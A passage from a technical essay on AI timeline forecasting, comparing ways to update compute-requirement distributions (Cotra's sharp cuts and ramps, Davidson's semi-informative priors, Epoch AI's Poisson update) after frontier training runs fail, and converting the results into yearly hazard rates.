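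Cotra instead adjusted the weights by judgement, and the adjustment does not quite match the cut. The report gives it as "almost a factor of ~2" against the lifetime hypothesis. If the hypothesis loses 30% of its probability, its weight should be multiplied by 0.7 before rescaling, a reduction by a factor of about 1.4. A factor of two would require removing half of the probability. A sharp cut at 10^27 FLOP, the hypothesis's median, would do that, but the ramp does not.

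The difference is small in practice, because the lifetime hypothesis was a minor part of the mixture either way. Cotra's final weight of 5% for it already includes the update. If we treat the hypotheses that lost under 5% as unchanged, a factor of 0.7 implies a weight of about 7% before the update, and a factor of one half implies about 9%. Applying the 2020 reduction to the published weights would count the same evidence twice.

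Reweighting has a larger effect at the other end of the distribution. Cotra assigned 10% to the possibility that transformative AI needs more compute than any of the six hypotheses predicts. No feasible training run can be evidence against this possibility, so its probability rises whenever the six hypotheses become less likely. If they lose 30% of their combined probability, their 90% shrinks to 63%, and the remaining 10% becomes 10 ÷ 73, or about 14%. Cotra thought a starting figure of 25% was also defensible, and the same loss would raise that to 32%.

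Cotra's model assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if it requires more compute than the evolution hypothesis estimates. Each training run near the frontier that fails to produce transformative AI therefore raises the probability that it will not arrive before 2100, even though a failure at 10^27 FLOP gives no specific evidence about whether 10^41 FLOP would be enough.

Some forecasters will find this lopsided. If transformative AI needed fifteen more orders of magnitude of compute, it would be surprising for AI to be as capable and profitable as it already is, so recent progress should count against very high requirements. This argument is reasonable, but it calls for a separate adjustment. Non-arrival rules out particular levels of compute, whereas rapid progress makes whole hypotheses less plausible, such as the evolution hypothesis and the remainder above it. The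 forecaster can lower the weights on those hypotheses directly, without changing the shape of the ramp.

### Three cuts of the running example

The running example has a centre of 32 and a standard deviation of 3, in 2023 terms. In those terms, the 2026 frontier is about 10^28.4 FLOP, which is 3.6 orders of magnitude, or 1.2 standard deviations, below the centre. A bell curve has 11.5% of its probability below that point.

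A sharp cut therefore removes about 12% of the probability and leaves 88.5%. Half of the remainder, or 44.2% of the original curve, lies above the new median, which puts the median at 10^32.4.

For a ramp, the forecaster averages the effect of sharp cuts along its length. If the ramp starts at 28.4 and is ℓ orders of magnitude long, the share removed is

(1 ÷ ℓ) × the integral of Φ((t − 32) ÷ 3) from t = 28.4 to t = 28.4 + ℓ

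where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A ramp one order long removes about 15%, and a ramp four orders long removes about 31%. There is a quick way to check these figures by hand: a sharp cut at the ramp's midpoint removes almost the same total, 15% for the short ramp and 30% for the long one.

| Cut | Probability removed | New median, FLOP | Probability between 10^28.4 and 10^29.4 |
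|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10^32 | 7.8% |
| Sharp | 12% | 10^32.4 | 8.8% |
| Ramp of one order | 15% | 10^32.6 | 4.9% |
| Ramp of four orders | 31% | 10^33.2 | 1.5% |

The medians differ by less than one order of magnitude, which is little for such a wide distribution. The last column, the probability that the next tenfold increase in effective compute will be enough, varies far more. A sharp cut raises this probability slightly, because rescaling increases all the probability above the frontier. Both ramps lower it, the longer one to about a sixth of its value under the sharp cut. Two forecasters who start from the same curve and agree on the frontier could therefore differ this much because they make different assumptions about what companies would have paid for.

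The choice between a sharp cut and a ramp mattered much less when the frontier was lower. In 2023, when the largest run was about 10^25 FLOP, a sharp cut would have removed 1% of the probability under this curve, and a ramp spanning four orders of magnitude would have removed 6%. By 2026 the gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 19, because the ramp now covers the part of the distribution where probability is concentrated. A forecaster who copies Cotra's method today, moving the start of the ramp to the new frontier and keeping its length, can no longer ignore that length as they could in 2020.

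### The right length for 2026

A ramp should extend about as far past the frontier as a company could have gone if it had wanted to. In 2020 this was a long way, because AlphaStar had cost $1 million and the companies best placed to build something larger had annual budgets in the tens of billions of dollars.

By 2025, the largest runs used a much bigger share of what companies had. Grok 4's training cost $490 million and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar. At that price, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs $1 billion, and the steps of a four-order ramp above it cost $10 billion, $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Giving the midpoint, the $100 billion step, a weight of one half means believing that, if a run of that size were enough, there was an even chance that somebody would already have carried it out, although no company has spent close to that on a single run.

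The top of the ramp is even harder to defend. In its 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI gave an 80% range of 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output for the most that anyone would spend on one training run, which is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the model's figure of $117 trillion for world output. A ramp that ends at $10 trillion counts non-arrival as evidence against runs that companies may never be able to afford, let alone have already declined to fund.

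Companies' accounts suggest a ramp of between one and two orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. If OpenAI had spent the whole budget on one run, that run could have been about ten times as large as those final runs combined. Even ten times is generous, because OpenAI would have given up the experiments that show researchers how to make a large run succeed.

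Anthropic's spending allows a higher figure. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, $40 billion would buy 4 × 10^28 FLOP, 1.6 orders of magnitude above a frontier of 10^27. However, that budget also covers computers that serve paying customers, and the computers are spread over many sites. The largest data centre could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, only 0.7 orders of magnitude above the frontier.

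These budgets have grown faster than the cost of individual runs. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows the most expensive run still costing hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Anthropic's total bill rose about ninetyfold over roughly the same period. Companies therefore have more room to exceed their largest runs than they had in 2023, which is a reason to keep some ramp rather than return to a sharp cut.

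Companies' beliefs have also changed since 2020, when a company might not have tried a larger run because its leaders did not expect scale to work. That was the main weakness in the market argument, but few leading developers now doubt that scale works. If a run three times the current record would clearly be transformative, a developer with the chips for it would probably have started it. The market argument is therefore more convincing than it was in 2020 for requirements just above the frontier, but less convincing further up because of limits on money and hardware, which fits a short, steep ramp.

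The continuity argument, by contrast, is now much weaker. Cotra pointed out in 2020 that machine learning had not yet had the massive economic effects one would expect just short of transformative AI. The absence of even intermediate effects was evidence against compute requirements only a few orders of magnitude away. Models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and customer demand for them helps justify spending tens of billions of dollars on compute. This falls well short of tenfold growth, but it is the kind of intermediate effect that was missing in 2020, so forecasters can no longer use its absence to justify a long ramp.

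Another check is to convert the ramp's length to time. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so an order of magnitude takes about seventeen months. A one-order ramp implies that companies could have been up to seventeen months ahead of where they are, which is plausible for developers that divide their chips between research, customers and training. A four-order ramp implies that they could have been almost six years ahead. If so, training compute should sometimes have jumped a thousandfold. Instead it has grown in much smaller steps, and if transformative AI comes from a larger run, that run will probably be only modestly larger than the one before it.

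One order of magnitude is therefore a sensible default for 2026, and the budgets can support about two at most. A two-order ramp would remove 20% of the probability in the running example and leave 2.6% in the first order of magnitude above the frontier, compared with 4.9% for the default. To avoid this choice, a forecaster can use an update that depends on how long developers have spent at each level of compute, as Epoch AI did in 2023.

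Where the ramp should start is also uncertain, because starting it at 10^28.4 means assuming that somebody has combined the largest scale with the best methods of 2026. To allow for this, the forecaster can place a one-order ramp below the frontier, from 10^27.4 to 10^28.4, and remove nothing above it. This removes about 9% of the probability in the running example, compared with 12% for the sharp cut. The next order of magnitude then has a probability of 8.5%, almost the same as the sharp cut's 8.8%. Extending the ramp one order above the frontier instead nearly halves that probability.

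## Treating each training run as a trial that failed

Truncation assumes that a training run with enough compute always produces transformative AI. If such a run is only likely to succeed, a failed run makes requirements at or below the compute it used less probable but doesn't rule them out. Two published forecasts start from this idea. Tom Davidson's forecast counts each rise in the record for training compute as a trial, and Epoch AI's counts the years that developers have spent at each level of compute.

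### Davidson's rule

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort and compute the field was using and that it had not yet succeeded. Davidson asks what this person should believe. Success means artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. This definition concerns ability and price, whereas Cotra's concerns economic growth.

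Laplace's classic rule for such problems gives the next trial a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of success if all n trials so far have failed. With one trial a year, the rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson's shorter account, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, compares this reasoning to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. A sensible guess has to start from the fact that buildings usually last for years.

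Davidson's rule lets the forecaster choose the starting point:

chance that the next trial succeeds = v ÷ (v/p + n)

Here p is the probability that the first trial succeeds, and n is the number of failures so far. The number of "virtual successes", v, controls how fast the estimate falls below p as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule is the special case where p is one half and v is 1.

The formula comes from assuming that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster describes uncertainty about that chance with a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters v and v/p − v. Its average is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, which is p. Each failure adds 1 to the second parameter, so after n failures the average is v ÷ (v/p + n). The number of trials needed for the first success follows a beta-geometric distribution.

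Suppose p is 1/100 and 100 trials have failed. With one virtual success, the chance for the next trial is 1 ÷ (100 + 100), or 1/200. With ten, it is 10 ÷ (1,000 + 100), or 1/110. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, explains that more virtual successes mean less initial uncertainty about how hard AGI is, so the same failures change the estimate less. Davidson chose the number of virtual successes, v, by asking which updates look reasonable. If the chance per trial really were 1/100, 100 straight failures would have only about a 37% chance of happening, so they should lower the estimate further than 1/110. With a tenth of a virtual success, 50 failures would lower the estimate to 1/600, which seemed far too large a drop. Davidson settled on values between 0.5 and 1.

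With v = 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials simplifies to

m ÷ (1/p + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central estimate of p for calendar-year trials is 1/300, based on how often ambitious research programmes and transformative technologies have succeeded in the past. With 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 more trials by the end of 2036, the chance of AGI by then is 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%.

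### Trials measured in compute

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort when compute is growing several-fold a year, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. A tenfold increase in compute contains about 231 such trials (log 10 ÷ log 1.01).

Percentages suit a forecaster who is unsure of the requirement by many orders of magnitude. If every extra FLOP counted as an equal trial, the step from 10^26 to 10^27 would contain nine times as many trials as all the steps before it. Davidson also justified the choice with a toy model of research, in which A is the level of AI technology and C is the record for compute:

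dA/dt = δ × A^φ × dC/dt

δ is a constant, and φ, which must be below 1, describes how past progress affects further progress. Solving this makes A proportional to C^(1/(1−φ)) once A is well above its starting level, so each 1% rise in compute raises the technology by the same percentage. If each such improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so does each 1% of compute. The exact size of the step is unimportant as long as the forecaster adjusts p to match.

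Choosing p is harder. Davidson's first method starts from the calendar-year figure of 1/300. In a typical research field, total researcher-years grow by about 4.3% a year, so one year contains roughly 4.2 rises of 1%. Davidson then assumes that doubling total research effort is worth about five doublings of compute, based on Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in image recognition, which is 5.5 doublings, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. Multiplying 300 by 4.2 and by 5 gives a p of about 1/6,300 for each 1% rise in compute.

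The count of failures starts from the amount of compute one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and the largest run, GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. GPT-3 therefore used almost 18 orders of magnitude more compute than the starting amount, which counts as about 4,100 failed trials. The choice of one dollar is arbitrary, but starting from $100 raises the result for 2036 by only about two percentage points.

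For the years to 2036, Davidson assumed that the price of compute would fall another hundredfold and that the largest run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. These two cases add about 770 and 1,470 trials, and the formula gives probabilities of roughly 7% and 12%, similar to Davidson's own results.

The second method takes p from biology. Under what Davidson calls the evolutionary anchor, developers have a 50% chance of success by the time a run uses as much compute as evolution did, 10^41 FLOP. Davidson starts counting trials at 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized program for two weeks, reasoning that developers would need at least that long to debug an AGI. The 20 orders of magnitude between these figures contain about 4,630 trials. With one virtual success, a 50% chance over that many trials means a p of about 1/4,630. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 13% in the cheaper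 case and 22% in the expensive one.

The lifetime anchor instead assumes a 50% chance by 10^24 FLOP, the computation a human brain performs in 30 years, and counts failures from 1956. Its median requirement is 17 orders of magnitude lower than the evolutionary anchor's, yet it gives lower probabilities for 2036, at 9% and 16%. GPT-3 had already come close to 10^24 FLOP, so under the lifetime anchor about half of the original probability had been ruled out by 2020. Under the evolutionary anchor, there were only about 570 failures to count. When a forecaster starts counting failures can therefore affect the forecast more than a huge difference in the estimated requirement.

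Davidson averaged these methods with one other to get the central estimate for compute trials in the table.

| One trial | AGI by 2036, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Compute trials give the highest probabilities mainly because Davidson expected compute to grow fast, which means many trials occur within a few years. Davidson lowered the last row slightly, to 2%, 13% and 22%, after considering half a virtual success as well as one.

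### How failures since 2020 change Davidson's estimate

The cheaper of the two cases implied that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the frontier in December 2026 is 10^27 FLOP, developers have passed the 2036 level about ten years early. That frontier is 3.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, which adds about 815 failures to the count.

These failures lower the estimate only slightly. Under the evolutionary anchor, the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute would produce AGI has fallen from 4.3% in 2020 to 3.7% now. Davidson had similarly argued that the failures up to 2020 were a reason to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 15%, but could not justify going below 5%. A forecaster who gives 1% must either have thought AGI extremely hard before counting any failures or be relying on evidence that the rule leaves out.

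The rule is mathematically equivalent to truncating a particular starting curve. The beta-geometric distribution assigns a probability to each possible number of trials needed for a first success. Learning that the first n trials failed removes the probability on those n and rescales the rest. The chance of success falls because the curve assigns less and less probability to each successive order of magnitude.

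Davidson's third method for compute trials uses a flat curve, under which each failure raises the chance of success at the next order of magnitude instead of lowering it. The curve spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, at 4% each, and keeps 20% for higher requirements. In 2020 the next order of magnitude had a probability of about 4.4%. If training runs reach 10^27 FLOP without success, six orders of magnitude are ruled out and 76% of the probability is left, so the next one has a probability of 4 ÷ 76, or 5.3%. Davidson preferred this curve for anyone confident that evolution's compute would be enough, because the beta-geometric family cannot represent a level of compute by which success is nearly certain. The forecaster's starting curve therefore determines whether failure raises or lowers the probability of success at the next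 tenfold increase.

Davidson accepted the objection that AI research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, but argued that the results depend far more on the inputs than on the mathematical form. One test assumed that AGI requires several steps in sequence. The annual chance of AGI started much lower than under the simple rule, but after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two, because the sequential model also treats the number of remaining steps as unknown.

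The more serious limitation is that the rule doesn't account for what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so the same omission probably makes the rule's near-term probabilities too low.

### Epoch AI's update by time

The Direct Approach model already has a distribution over compute requirements and needs a way to update it. Epoch AI did this by treating the arrival of transformative AI as a Poisson process, in which an event happens at random at some average rate. If the rate is r per year, the probability of no event in t years is exp(−r × t). Epoch AI let the rate grow with compute raised to the power 0.3 and described the rest of the procedure in words. Written as a formula, the description amounts to

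L = exp(−Σ t × (C ÷ C*)^0.3)

C is a level of compute that developers have reached, t is the number of years they spent there, and the sum runs over all the levels. C* is the compute at which we would expect one arrival a year, and its starting distribution is Epoch AI's distribution over requirements. L is the likelihood of non-arrival used in Bayes' rule.

Epoch AI used three periods: eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. If the requirement C* is 10^25 FLOP, the first period contributes 8 × (10^−8)^0.3, or 0.03, the second 2 × (10^−2)^0.3, or 0.50, and the third 1. The total is 1.53, and exp(−1.53) is about 22%. A requirement equal to the largest run of 2023 therefore keeps about a fifth of its probability before rescaling, whereas cutting off the distribution just above that run would reduce its probability to zero. The single year at 10^25 accounts for about two thirds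 of the total, and the eight years at 10^17 for about 2%.

To extend the update to 2026, the forecaster adds the new runs, converted to 2023 terms. In those terms, the frontier is about 10^28.4 FLOP. The third column below adds one year at that level. The last column also adds the two years between 2023 and 2026, at 10^26.1 and 10^27.3 FLOP, which spaces the growth evenly.

| C*, FLOP | Likelihood to 2023 | With a year at 10^28.4 | With 2024 and 2025 as well |
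|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.2% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10^25 | 22% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10^27 | 68% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 10^28 | 82% | 22% | 9% |
| 10^30 | 95% | 68% | 55% |
| 10^32 | 99% | 91% | 86% |

Someone who forgot the conversion and added a year at 10^27 would get 84% instead of 68% for a C* of 10^30. It may also be too early to count a full year for the largest 2026 models. If a model has been in use for only three months, the forecaster can enter 0.25 for t, which is a convenient way to handle the delay between finishing a run and seeing its effects.

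In the running example, Epoch AI's three periods remove about 6% of the probability. The full sequence to 2026 removes 29% and moves the median to 10^33. It leaves 3.1% in the first order of magnitude above the frontier, compared with 8.8% after a sharp cut. The Poisson update behaves much like Cotra's four-order ramp, which removes 31%. But the ramp lowers the probability of requirements above the frontier because companies could have paid for larger runs, while the Poisson update lowers it because developers who came close to C* had some chance of succeeding anyway. A forecaster who applies both needs a separate reason for each.

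Most of this is due to the exponent, a. Smoothness matters a great deal near the frontier, as the ramps showed, but Epoch AI fixed a at 0.3 on the grounds that it only determines how smooth the update is. L rises from 10% to 90% over 1.34 ÷ a orders of magnitude, which is 4.5 orders of magnitude when a is 0.3 and 1.3 when a is 1. With a at 1, the same sequence of runs removes 14% of the running example and leaves 6.3% in the next order of magnitude, twice as much as before.

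An exponent of 0.3 also makes success depend only loosely on compute. Developers with a thousandth of C* would have a 12% chance of producing transformative AI in a year, and developers with exactly C* would have a 37% chance of failing. Yet the model's forecast of future years uses a strict threshold. A forecaster who copies the procedure should use the same assumption for both past and future. Under the loose relationship, the forecast should include some chance of arrival below the requirement. Under the strict threshold, past failures should have ruled out nearly all requirements below the compute already used.

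The update leaves some probability on requirements that developers have already exceeded, about 0.7% in the 2026 version of the running example. Under a threshold model, those cases would mean that transformative AI already exists, so a forecaster who mixes the methods has to remove them before simulating.

### Shrinking the distribution towards 10^25

Epoch AI made another adjustment because of how it had estimated the requirement. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out the original method, which estimates how much compute a model would need to imitate human work so well that a trained expert could not tell the difference over a long stretch of output. A model that can do this for scientific papers could presumably automate much of science. But developers may find a way to automate reasoning with less compute than imitation takes, so the estimate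 is a soft upper bound.

To turn the bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI shrank the distribution by a factor of 5/7 around 10^25 FLOP:

new exponent = 25 + (5/7) × (old exponent − 25)

The correction is larger for higher requirements. It lowers a requirement of 10^32 to 10^30 and one of 10^39 to 10^35, but leaves one of 10^25 unchanged. This fits Epoch AI's view that the bound was unlikely to be too high by more than a few orders of magnitude.

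Shrinking the scale concentrates the probability, which restores some of what the Poisson update removed from just above 10^25. In the running example, the order of magnitude between 10^25 and 10^26 starts with 1.3% of the probability. The update to 2023 reduces this to 0.5%, and the shrinkage raises it to 0.9%. Strictly, the shrinkage should come before the update because it corrects the starting estimate, but that order gives 0.8%, so the difference is small here.

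The factor of 5/7 is a judgement about one method of estimation, so a forecaster whose distribution was never meant as an upper bound has no reason to apply it. Someone updating Epoch AI's distribution for 2026 should not shrink it again around the new frontier, because three more years without transformative AI do not make the original bound any looser.

Updating on failure also limits how far other optimistic assumptions can move the forecast. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, varied the model's estimates of how good an imitation must be and how quickly people can detect one. Pessimistic changes delayed the median arrival date by decades. Optimistic changes barely moved it, and none brought it earlier than 2025, because the model had already lowered the probability of compute requirements that developers had met. A forecaster who tests a model this way can expect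 the same lopsided result, which is not a sign that the short forecast is robust.

### Which rule to use

The rules differ most clearly when progress in compute stops. Suppose developers spend a year at 10^28.4 FLOP of effective compute without setting a new record. A sharp cut does not change, and neither does Davidson's estimate if a trial is a rise in compute. Epoch AI's rule keeps removing probability. For a C* of 10^30, each further year at 10^28.4 FLOP multiplies the likelihood by 0.72.

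The reverse holds when compute grows quickly. Compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, which Davidson's rule counts as roughly 160 trials. It would count the same number if all that growth happened in a month. Under Epoch AI's rule, a level of compute that developers passed through in a month would count for a twelfth of a year, however large the jump to that level.

| Rule | Effect of a year without a new record | Chance that the next tenfold increase is enough |
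|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut | none | 8.8% |
| Ramp of one order | none | 4.9% |
| Poisson, exponent 1 | lowers low requirements further | 6.3% |
| Poisson, exponent 0.3 | lowers low requirements further | 3.1% |
| Davidson's compute trials, evolutionary anchor | none | 3.7% |

The first four figures apply the rules to the running example. The last figure has its own starting curve, is about AGI, and counts physical FLOP from 10^27, so it is close to the others partly by luck.

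A sharp cut is easy to check because it depends only on the starting distribution and the frontier. The result is right if a training run with sufficient compute would have visibly succeeded. However, because the probability jumps at the frontier, a small error in measured compute can move a requirement from zero probability to its full share of the probability.

Epoch AI's rule avoids the step and gives developers time to make use of each level of compute. This is realistic, since researchers did not exhaust what they could do with 10^25 FLOP in the first month they had it. However, the rule counts years rather than attempts, so thirty models at one level in a year count the same as one. It also attributes every long failure to a lack of compute. If the real obstacle were a missing idea that no amount of compute could replace, ten years at the same level would still keep raising the estimated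 requirement.

Davidson's rule suits a forecaster who does not trust any estimate of the compute requirement, since it needs only a rough idea of how hard the problem looked at the start. Someone who already has a distribution like Cotra's should not apply the rule on top of a cut, because that would count the same failures twice. The rule works better as an independent check. If a distribution gives the next order of magnitude a probability of 30%, the forecaster should be able to explain what they know about AI that justifies a figure so much higher than Davidson's 4%.

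The Poisson form with an exponent near 1 is a reasonable choice in 2026 for a forecaster who starts from a compute-requirement distribution. It allows for failed attempts and for how new the latest models are, and its transition is about as short as the ramp of one to two orders of magnitude that companies' budgets support. An exponent of 0.3 is harder to defend now that the frontier has reached the part of the distribution where the choice of exponent matters. It would mean that developers had a substantial chance of building transformative AI with a thousandth of the compute it normally takes, and a forecaster who believes that has little reason to base the forecast on compute.

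## Turning the updated distribution into a yearly probability

An updated distribution gives the probability that the next tenfold increase in compute will be enough for transformative AI. To get a probability for next year, the forecaster also needs to know how much of that increase developers will achieve in a year.

### The hazard formula

Let x be the base-ten logarithm of the frontier's effective compute, and g its growth in orders of magnitude a year. Let f be the density of the distribution before the update, and F(x) the share of it that lies below x. A sharp cut at the frontier removes F(x) and leaves 1 − F(x). During the next year the frontier moves from x to x + g, and transformative AI arrives if the requirement lies between the two:

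probability of arrival next year = (F(x + g) − F(x)) ÷ (1 − F(x))

If the density hardly changes over that stretch, the share between x and x + g is about g × f(x), which gives the hazard rate:

h = g × f(x) ÷ (1 − F(x))

The ratio f(x) ÷ (1 − F(x)) is the hazard per order of magnitude, and multiplying it by g converts it to a hazard per year.

In the running example, f(28.4) is 0.065 and a sharp cut leaves 88.5% of the probability, so the hazard is 0.065/0.885, or about 7.3% per order of magnitude. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the recent rate in the retrospective on Cotra's forecast, g is log10(10.7), or 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, and the hazard is about 7.5% a year. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review of the evidence by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, estimates 12-fold yearly growth, from four times as much compute and algorithms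 three times as efficient. That raises the hazard only to 7.9%. Halving g from 1.03 lowers the hazard to 3.8%.

These figures are somewhat too low because the formula uses only the density at the start of the year, and the density rises by about 40% as the frontier moves from 10^28.4 to 10^29.4 FLOP. The exact expression gives 9.1% for next year, or 4.2% if growth halves. With growth of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the two methods would agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point. At current growth rates, it is better to calculate the probability with the exact expression and use the formula to see what the probability depends on.

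The formula also fails after a ramp that starts at the frontier. The ramp leaves a density of zero there, so the formula gives h = 0 even though the chance of arrival next year is above zero. The forecaster has to add up the probability that the ramp leaves between x and x + g, which is about 5% in the running example with a ramp of one order of magnitude.

Even when the density is constant, h is a rate, and a high rate is noticeably larger than the probability of arrival within the year. If the rate stays at h all year, that probability is 1 − exp(−h). A rate of 7.5% gives a probability of 7.2%, a negligible difference, but a rate of 50% gives a probability of 39%.

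Uncertainty about g is easier to handle, as long as g is unrelated to the requirement. Because h is proportional to g, the forecaster can use the average of the possible growth rates. A small chance of extremely fast growth can raise this average well above the most likely value.

### Distributions whose hazard rises and distributions whose hazard falls

Suppose a forecaster is certain that some amount of compute, 10^U FLOP, would be enough, and spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude below it. The density is then 1 ÷ (U − a), where a is the lower end, and the share above the frontier is (U − x) ÷ (U − a). Dividing one by the other removes a:

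h = g ÷ (U − x)

The hazard rises as the frontier approaches the upper limit. At the current growth rate, it is 10% a year with ten orders of magnitude left, 21% with five and 51% with two. Once less than a year's growth is left, arrival within the year is certain. Anyone who claims to be sure of an upper limit should therefore expect the probability of arrival to rise after each unsuccessful year. If that seems wrong to them, they are probably less sure of the limit than they thought.

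Davidson's rule gives nearly the opposite result. Under the evolutionary anchor with one virtual success, the forecaster starts counting at 10^21 FLOP, and 1/p is equal to 20 orders of magnitude's worth of trials. The chance of success per order of magnitude is then roughly 1 ÷ (20 + x − 21), so

h = g ÷ (x − 1)

where x and g now refer to physical compute. In the uniform case the denominator shrinks as compute grows, and here it grows. The hazard per order of magnitude falls from 5% at 10^21 FLOP to 3.8% at 10^27 and 2.5% at 10^41. This distribution has a long upper tail, so each failure makes it more likely that the requirement is very far away.

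A bell curve has thin tails, so its hazard keeps rising. In the running example, the hazard is 7.3% per order of magnitude at the current frontier, 16% two orders further on, and 29% at four. This continued rise assumes that some amount of compute is certain to be enough. If the forecaster reserves 10% for the possibility that no amount is, the current hazard is 6.5%. It peaks at about 30% near 10^35 FLOP and falls to 13% by 10^38, because by then most of the remaining probability is on compute alone never working. Reserving the 10% therefore has little effect on next year's forecast, but a large effect on later forecasts if scaling keeps failing.

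### Slower growth in compute

The yearly probability can also fall while the hazard per order of magnitude is still rising. The next table follows the running example after a sharp cut, with effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year until the end of 2030. It then shows the results for 2031 if growth continues at that rate, drops to fourfold, or drops to twofold.

| Year | Growth in effective compute | Probability, given no arrival before that year | Probability as seen from December 2026 |
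|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10.7-fold | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2028 | 10.7-fold | 13% | 12% |
| 2029 | 10.7-fold | 18% | 15% |
| 2030 | 10.7-fold | 24% | 15% |
| 2031 | 10.7-fold | 30% | 15% |
| 2031 | fourfold | 18% | 9% |
| 2031 | twofold | 9% | 4% |

If developers stopped raising their budgets and lengthening their training runs, growth would fall to about fourfold a year, assuming chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year per dollar and algorithms threefold, the rates Epoch AI uses. If algorithmic progress also slowed to 1.5-fold a year, growth would be about twofold.

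In the twofold case, the probability for 2031 is less than half that for 2030 because developers are trying fewer new levels of compute each year. Nobody has learned anything discouraging about the requirement, and the yearly probability would recover if growth did. By contrast, faster growth would only partly make up for a fall caused by a long upper tail.

The sudden drop in the table also depends on knowing when growth will slow. If the forecaster gives even odds to the twofold case beginning in 2031 or growth continuing, the probability for that year is the average of 9% and 30%, or about 19%. Averaging over many possible dates makes the drop gradual.

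Governments could also deliberately slow growth in effective compute. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 forecast argued that an international limit on compute is more feasible than people assume, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are easy to control. A forecast that leaves out this possibility is conditional on no coordinated slowdown. If transformative AI arrives as soon as effective compute reaches the required level, halting growth would reduce the hazard to zero for as long as the halt lasted.

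### Cotra's 2022 figures

In 2022 Cotra published a revised personal forecast with earlier dates than the 2020 report. It gave transformative AI a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. To find the average hazard between two dates n years apart, with cumulative probabilities P1 and P2, the calculation is

average hazard = 1 − ((1 − P2) ÷ (1 − P1))^(1/n)

| Interval | Cumulative probability | Percentage points per year | Average hazard per year |
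|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0% to 15% | 1.9 | 2.0% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 15% to 35% | 3.3 | 4.4% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 35% to 50% | 3.8 | 6.3% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 50% to 60% | 1.0 | 2.2% |

Cotra described the middle two intervals in percentage points, as "over 3%" and "almost 4%" a year. Those are probabilities as seen from 2022, so they are lower than the hazards.

Several commenters objected to the steep fall after 2040. One calculated that if transformative AI has not arrived by 2040, the figures imply only a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2050 (10 ÷ 50), and said their own probability would be much higher. Another thought the figures were too high just before the fall, since they imply a 23% chance of arrival by 2040 if transformative AI has not arrived by 2036 (15 ÷ 65).

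Cotra replied that a short period of high yearly probability followed by a longer period of low probability was not necessarily a bad sign. Spending on training was rising fast in 2022, which was possible because it had started low. If the boom did not produce transformative AI, by some point in the 2040s or 2050s developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training, and further increases would be hard. The probability would then grow more slowly because the inputs were growing more slowly. Cotra added that it was not clear exactly how this would work out.

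The first commenter accepted that growth would slow at some point, but answered that the figures require being quite sure that it slows right around 2040. This seems right. In the hazard formula, a fall from 6.3% to 2.2% means that g drops to about a third of its former value, or less if the hazard per order of magnitude is still rising. Cotra's reply is a good reason to expect the hazard to decline, but a forecaster who thinks the slowdown could come at any time between 2035 and 2050 should have the hazard decline gradually over those years.

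The other dispute concerned the near term. Cotra had also mentioned a probability of roughly 10% by 2026. Together with 15% by 2030, this implies an average hazard of 2.6% a year up to 2026, then 1.4% until 2030, then 4.4%. Some commenters saw no reason for the dip. One suggested lowering the 2026 figure to 5%, which makes the hazards 1.3%, 2.7% and 4.4%. Another proposed keeping the 10% but moving it to 2027 or 2028. A third defended the dip with Cotra's reasoning about the 2040s, arguing that growth in compute might reach its limits before 2026.

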